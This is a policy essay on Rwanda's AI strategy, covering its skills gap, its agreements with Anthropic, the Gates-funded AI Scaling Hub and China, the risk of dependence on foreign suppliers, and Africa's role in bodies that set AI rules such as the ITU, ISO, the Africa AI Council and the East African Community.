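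Much of the disagreement comes from counting different skills together. A teacher can learn to use a chatbot in days, but learning to adapt a model to Kinyarwanda or audit one takes years of study and practice. A government could train thousands of teachers and still have very few people who can do that specialist work.

Training more specialists may not help much either if they all work for employers in Berlin. An engineer who works remotely from Kigali still lives and spends money in Rwanda, which is better for the country than emigration, but does not build Rwandan systems. Getting specialists to build those systems would also require higher pay or interesting work in Rwanda.

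### What the partners offer

Rwanda's most detailed public agreement with an AI company is a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. WeeTracker's *Rwanda Signs Landmark AI Deal With Anthropic, Betting Big On Tech Leapfrog* (2026) dates the announcement to 17 February 2026. According to Anthropic, the agreement gives government developers access to Claude and its coding tool, along with training and usage credits. The company will also support health goals such as eliminating cervical cancer. The agreement includes an earlier education deal, which covered 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for eight African countries.

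In their statements, the Government of Rwanda promises "strong country ownership" and Anthropic refers to local autonomy. Neither explains who owns the data and tools the work produces, or what happens after three years. Both quote Ingabire, not Iradukunda.

He has been the government's voice on the AI Scaling Hub. In October 2025 he told senators that the Gates Foundation's funding had risen from $7.5 million to $17.5 million, The New Times reported. The hub is to give start-ups money, computing resources and mentoring. Its five main projects are:

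- remote medical consultations, with AI that assesses symptoms and gives advice in Kinyarwanda
- forecasts of demand for medicines
- ultrasound scans that nurses and midwives can carry out with little training
- farming advice by phone
- automatic marking of primary-school work in English and mathematics

Iradukunda defended the education project by arguing that AI could give pupils personal support in overcrowded classrooms. The project fits his preference for applied AI, since a school can measure whether pupils learn more. But the published plan covers only English and mathematics, so it would not help with lessons in Kinyarwanda.

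The talks with China are at a much earlier stage. Iradukunda met Ambassador Gao Wenqi in January 2026 to discuss smart education, digital infrastructure in schools and partnerships for what he called "knowledge sharing, research, and innovation" (Birori, 2026, *Rwanda, China forge technology alliance*). Birori reports no signed commitments. The meeting suggests that Rwanda wants more than one supplier, which would strengthen its position if it could move services between them.

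### Ability or dependence

Some partnerships have built lasting local skills. CLEAR Global's *Supporting digital inclusion for Kinyarwanda speakers* describes how the foreign non-profit worked with Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, on machine translation between English and Kinyarwanda. By CLEAR Global's own account, the work strengthened the company's technical capacity for later projects. Digital Umuganda is still active, and its chief executive has been pressing public bodies to publish text in formats that AI developers can use.

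Refusing help would also have drawbacks. George (2026) reports in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 patients. If a foreign tool helps a nurse find a dangerous pregnancy this year, waiting a decade for a Rwandan tool is hard to justify.

George argues that AI partnerships can bind countries to a donor's priorities, standards and suppliers, much like tied aid, which the recipient must spend on the donor's own goods. Anthropic's credits are fairly similar to tied aid because a government can spend them only on Anthropic's models. Developers who learn on those models will tend to build around them, and by the time the credits run out, switching suppliers may cost more than paying Anthropic to keep using its models.

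A foreign government can also interrupt the supply. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to shut off access to two of its most powerful models (Whitehead, 2026, *US Government Orders Anthropic to Shut Off Access to Claude Fable 5*). It is unclear whether this affected anyone in Rwanda. A later Fable model is now publicly available, but a hospital cannot suspend its work while the US government and an American company settle a dispute.

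Publishing the contracts would settle part of the argument, because they should show whether Rwanda keeps the recordings, the corrections its nurses and teachers make, and any model that a partner adapts using them. The open Kinyarwanda voice data is a good precedent because developers can keep using it regardless of who paid to collect it.

Rwanda could also test whether it can switch AI providers before it has to. It could run a service on a rival model for a week and compare the answers, using a set of Kinyarwanda questions that the government owns. This need not be expensive, since the Dartmouth team used three trained reviewers and about 600 articles to find serious failures. If the service broke down, or nobody in Rwanda knew how to move it, the partnership would have created dependence, even if it had trained many people.

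ALX, a technology training company, published first-year results of the education programme with Anthropic and the government in November 2026, according to Whitehead (2026), in *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*. All three partners have a stake in the programme's success, so an outside evaluation would carry more weight, particularly one that followed the participants for several years.

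Where those people end up matters more than how many certificates they earn. AllAfrica reports that Olivier Twagirayezu had spent five years at Smart Africa before he joined the Gates-funded hub. His later move to the National AI Agency is encouraging because it shows that the state can keep an experienced manager, but it doesn't show that the hub produced one. Better evidence would be the number of engineers who maintain Rwandan systems three years after a partner trained them, and how many of them could take on the job that Mabuka could not fill.

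## Africa's part in setting AI rules

In November 2025 Iradukunda spoke for Rwanda in Baku at the World Telecommunication Development Conference, organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. He asked ITU member states to vote for Rwanda to serve another term on the ITU Council, from 2027 to 2030.

He cited Rwanda's work on AI to support the request. In the text of the speech, published under the name of the Government of Rwanda, he quotes Kagame's warning that Africa "cannot afford to be left behind". He also points to the AI summit Rwanda held in Kigali in April and says the country "championed" the creation of the Africa AI Council.

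Rwanda was re-elected to the ITU Council in Doha in November 2026 and has been a member since 2010, according to RNA News' *Rwanda re-elected to the ITU Council for 2027–2030* (2026). The Council consists of 48 of the union's 194 members, according to the ITU's *Election process PP22*, and governs the union between the full conferences held every four years. Each region has a fixed number of seats, so the vote decided which African states would sit on the Council but did not give Africa more seats.

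The seat gives Rwanda a say in the ITU's programmes, which will include AI. Governments meeting in Doha made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority for the next four years, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. But specialist study groups draft the standards, and a country influences the standards mainly by sending experts to those groups.

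### The case for taking part

The argument for an African role in writing AI rules can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI rules reflect the situation of the people who write them.
2. African countries bear the effects of AI and of the rules.
3. Those who bear the effects of rules should help to write them.
4. So African countries should help to write AI rules and not only adopt them.

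To illustrate the first premise, suppose a well-meaning committee of English speakers drafts a safety standard for medical chatbots. The standard requires developers to test for dangerous errors but does not specify a language. A chatbot could pass every test in English and still misinterpret a hungry patient in Kigali who uses the ordinary Kinyarwanda phrase about dying of hunger.

Iradukunda did not state any of the three premises in Baku. His request for votes implies the conclusion, at least for Rwanda. He also quoted Kagame, but Kagame was urging African leaders to invest in infrastructure, train workers and integrate their economies, not talking about rules. In the published text of Iradukunda's speech, the quotation is that Africa must "adapt, cooperate and compete", whereas The New Times, which reported Kagame's original remarks, has "adopt". The newspaper is probably right, since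 the text of the speech also has "I coat" for "I quote". If so, Kagame was telling Africans to take up AI, which they could do no matter who set the rules.

Other African officials have come closer to the argument:

- On the first premise, an African Union keynote to the G20 Africa AI Summit called for governance "tailored to African realities".
- On the second, Chad's digital minister told a UN meeting in July 2026 that AI's development was in very few hands and that African countries faced risks from it, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.
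- On the third, Ingabire reminded the same meeting of a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, to give everyone "an equal voice" in shaping AI.
- Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, stated the conclusion at the Kigali summit. She said the Union wanted Africans to take a coordinated part "in defining the rules that will govern AI".

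The second premise is hard to dispute. The first has some support from an ITU press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which says that countries with advanced AI sectors have mostly shaped the existing frameworks. The ITU helps to run the meeting that is supposed to correct this imbalance, so it has a reason to stress it. And even if rich countries wrote most of the rules, some of those rules may still suit Africa. A ban on selling untested medical tools, for example, would protect patients anywhere.

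The third premise justifies having a say but doesn't establish how much of one. It also applies within countries, which is awkward for ministers who invoke it abroad.

### What each body can decide

African governments have several routes to influence over AI rules, and most of them lead to advice or voluntary commitments.

| Route | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| Kigali summit and declaration, April 2025 | Political commitments by the governments that signed |
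| Africa AI Council | Recommendations |
| East African AI strategy, 2026–2031 | Shared priorities for eight states, once ministers adopt them |
| Technical standards bodies | Voluntary standards, which laws and contracts can make compulsory |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | No rules; governments and others exchange views and experience |

Iradukunda's ministry and C4IR hosted the Kigali summit on 3 and 4 April 2025, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. More than 1,000 people from over 95 countries attended, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why young people will shape Africa's AI future* (2025). The summit ended with a declaration signed by 52 countries, the African Union and Smart Africa, according to the list of signatories in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reproduces the text. In Geneva, Ingabire put the number of countries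 at 49, and the difference is unexplained.

The signatories promise shared open datasets, regional data centres, an "Africa-first" approach to public procurement and the $60 billion fund that Iradukunda mentioned in his newsletter note. They commit firmly on computing power, saying they "shall ensure" that universities and start-ups get affordable access. On regulation, they commit only to supporting national policies in line with the African Union's strategy and a platform for sharing good practice. They set no deadlines or penalties. They also make no direct demands of the foreign governments and companies behind the models Africans use, so the declaration is mostly a plan for Africa's own AI economy.

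The declaration also endorsed the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, formally established it in November 2025 to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations", according to The Herald's *Smart Africa's board unveils inaugural AI council*. Iradukunda's claim that Rwanda championed the Council is fair but incomplete. Kagame himself credited the African Union, Smart Africa and the ITU when he spoke in Kigali, and Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* says Smart Africa initiated it.

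The Council first met in person in March 2026, on the sidelines of a mobile industry fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reports that a Smart Africa official spoke afterwards of progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but reports no specific recommendation. Brookings is more specific, proposing that the Council convene a working group on AI safety and security and then set up a permanent regional task force.

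The East African Community, a bloc of eight states that includes Rwanda, has gone further towards common rules. In a declaration on AI adopted in Kigali on 1 April 2026, its ministers pledged to build AI for regional languages such as Kiswahili, train it on East African data, store the data in the region and have local institutions govern it, according to Kampala Post's *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty*. Experts from all eight states then met in Kampala to validate a strategy for 2026 to 2031. Ministers had yet to adopt it in mid-November, when they still had a draft before them, Whitehead (2026) reports in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*. The Community has its own legislative assembly, so this process could eventually produce binding law.

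Standards bodies work at a much more technical level. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes guidance on how organisations should manage AI systems. National standards bodies can join the committee that drafts it, where each can comment on the wording and has one vote. The Rwanda Standards Board takes part, and ISO held its annual meeting in Kigali in October 2025. ISO standards are voluntary, but a hospital can require one in a contract and a government can write one into law. An ISO standard might therefore affect the Kigali clinic sooner than the summit declaration.

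The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every government has an equal seat, but its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Ingabire, the Rwandan member of the Africa AI Council, gave Rwanda's statement. She told the meeting that it was hard for entrepreneurs to expand "when every market has a different rulebook" and that African countries were already harmonising their rules.

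It is hard to show that African participation has changed a rule. The World Economic Forum writes that Rwanda's work in ISO is making Africa's voice heard, but gives no example of an African proposal that altered the wording of a standard. No such case has come to light elsewhere, for standards or UN texts. One may well exist without being publicly known, because these bodies often keep drafts and comments private. CircleID notes that even the provisional final texts from Doha are open only to authorised ITU users. If African governments want to prove that participation works, comparing the wording of one clause before and after an African proposal would be better evidence than another count of delegates.

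### Votes without models

One objection is that a seat in AI rule-making brings little influence while other countries own the models and the computing power. Kagame said in Kigali that technological development was concentrated in a few countries, and Ingabire told the Geneva meeting that a handful of wealthy countries have over half of the world's data centres. A vote in Geneva could not have reversed the US government's June 2026 order for Anthropic to shut off two models.

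African governments have two kinds of leverage. Africa's 54 states have about 28 per cent of the votes in the ITU, enough to matter when the other regions disagree. They can also set conditions on what their citizens and public bodies buy. The European Union has fewer leading AI companies than the United States or China, but developers follow its rules because they want to sell in its single market.

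A large company would not change a product for access to Rwanda's market alone, but it might for access to 50 countries with the same requirement, particularly if their governments bought AI together. So this reply depends on the harmonisation that Ingabire described, which is progressing unevenly. Waitathu reports in *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework* that COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa to which Rwanda also belongs, is developing its own AI frameworks. Rwanda could end up with guidance from COMESA, the East African Community, Smart Africa and the African Union, and any differences among the four would add to the fragmentation they are meant to end.

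Even a united Africa would have little influence over how an American laboratory trains its most powerful models, but it could have much more over the conditions for using AI in African clinics, schools and banks.

### Rwanda and the other governments

Rwanda is prominent in most of these efforts. It hosted the summit and the East African ministers, Kagame chairs the board above the Africa AI Council, and Ingabire is one of the Council's seven ministers. This does not mean that Rwanda can speak for Africa. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025), written by a participant in the summit, says that African countries are at very different stages of adopting AI and have varied priorities.

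Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are missing from the published list of signatories. The list includes no reason for either absence, but Congo accuses Rwanda of backing rebels on its territory, so it would be unlikely to accept a Rwandan minister as its representative.

Iradukunda can fairly reply that he spoke in Baku for the Government of Rwanda and asked for votes for Rwanda. Other African states have their own seats at the ITU and the UN, and Chad's minister used his country's seat in Geneva to propose regional governance for Central Africa. Rwanda can also legitimately promote positions other governments have signed. Tanzania and Congo have a say in the East African Community's strategy because both are members.

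This reply answers only part of the objection. Hosts choose the speakers and the theme, and they often influence the first draft. The Kigali summit's theme was Africa's young workforce, which suits Rwanda's emphasis on skills. A government more worried about elections or policing might have chosen a different theme. Rotating the summit among countries would be an easy way to reduce the problem.

### People whom ministers may leave out

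A government can take part in setting AI rules without representing everyone it governs. After the summit, several African and international organisations sent its organisers a public joint statement, which appears in CIPESA's *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025). They praised the event but wrote that "some critical voices need to be involved in decision-making spaces". They asked for decent AI jobs, meaningful public participation in AI governance, and money to support it.

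The Africa AI Council illustrates their concern. Under the declaration, the Council was to include experts from government, business, civil society and academia. Besides the seven ministers, it has eight independent members from organisations including the Gates Foundation, Orange, Microsoft and Google, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled*. A company that sells AI to African governments thus helps advise them on AI policy. Its expertise is useful, but a trade union or patients' group would ask different questions.

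The UN consultation before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from all regions and from people who chose to write, so they are not a survey of African opinion. They are still some evidence that ministers and other groups want different things, which makes it risky to assume that a minister's priorities are the public's.

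Kiswahili is a sensible choice for a regional project because so many East Africans share it, but a ministry could meet the East African pledge without helping people who speak only Kinyarwanda, let alone a language with a few thousand speakers.

The defence is that ministers are not the only Africans involved. Smart Africa invited nominations to the Council and its working groups from academics and civil society. Three researchers from AI laboratories at African public universities sit on the UN's 40-member independent scientific panel on AI, according to IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research. Panel members serve in a personal capacity. These openings help experts more than they help workers and patients. Smart Africa could answer much of the criticism by publishing the Council's draft recommendations for comment and explaining which comments it rejected. This would take more time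 and money, which is presumably why the joint statement asks for resources as well as seats.

### Borrowed rules

A small state could avoid most of this effort by adopting another region's rules. Its officials could then rely on that region's existing guidance and court rulings. A start-up in Kigali that already met European requirements at home could sell in Europe with less extra paperwork. This is a serious argument for a country short of AI specialists, because sending experts to standards meetings takes them away from work in Rwanda.

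Rwanda's 2021 data law borrows many concepts from the European Union's data protection regulation, including controllers, processors, data protection officers and impact assessments. But it also makes storage in Rwanda the default, and the European regulation has no equivalent default. Rwanda's law shows that a country can adopt most of a law from elsewhere and still write the parts it cares about itself.

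Copying everything would be risky because rules depend on institutions to carry them out. If a law requires an independent audit of every medical AI system but the country has no qualified auditors, officials must either keep useful tools out or ignore the law. Indonesia's minister summed up this concern in Geneva as "capacity before compliance". The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue* recommends agreement on broad principles, with flexible frameworks that African countries can fit to their own economies. The exception is human rights, for which it recommends firm red lines and ideally a global convention.

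Rwanda could therefore adopt most technical standards unchanged and send its few specialists to help write the clauses where its situation differs from other countries'. A good first proposal would be a requirement to test medical tools in the languages patients speak, since few other governments have a reason to push for testing in Kinyarwanda.
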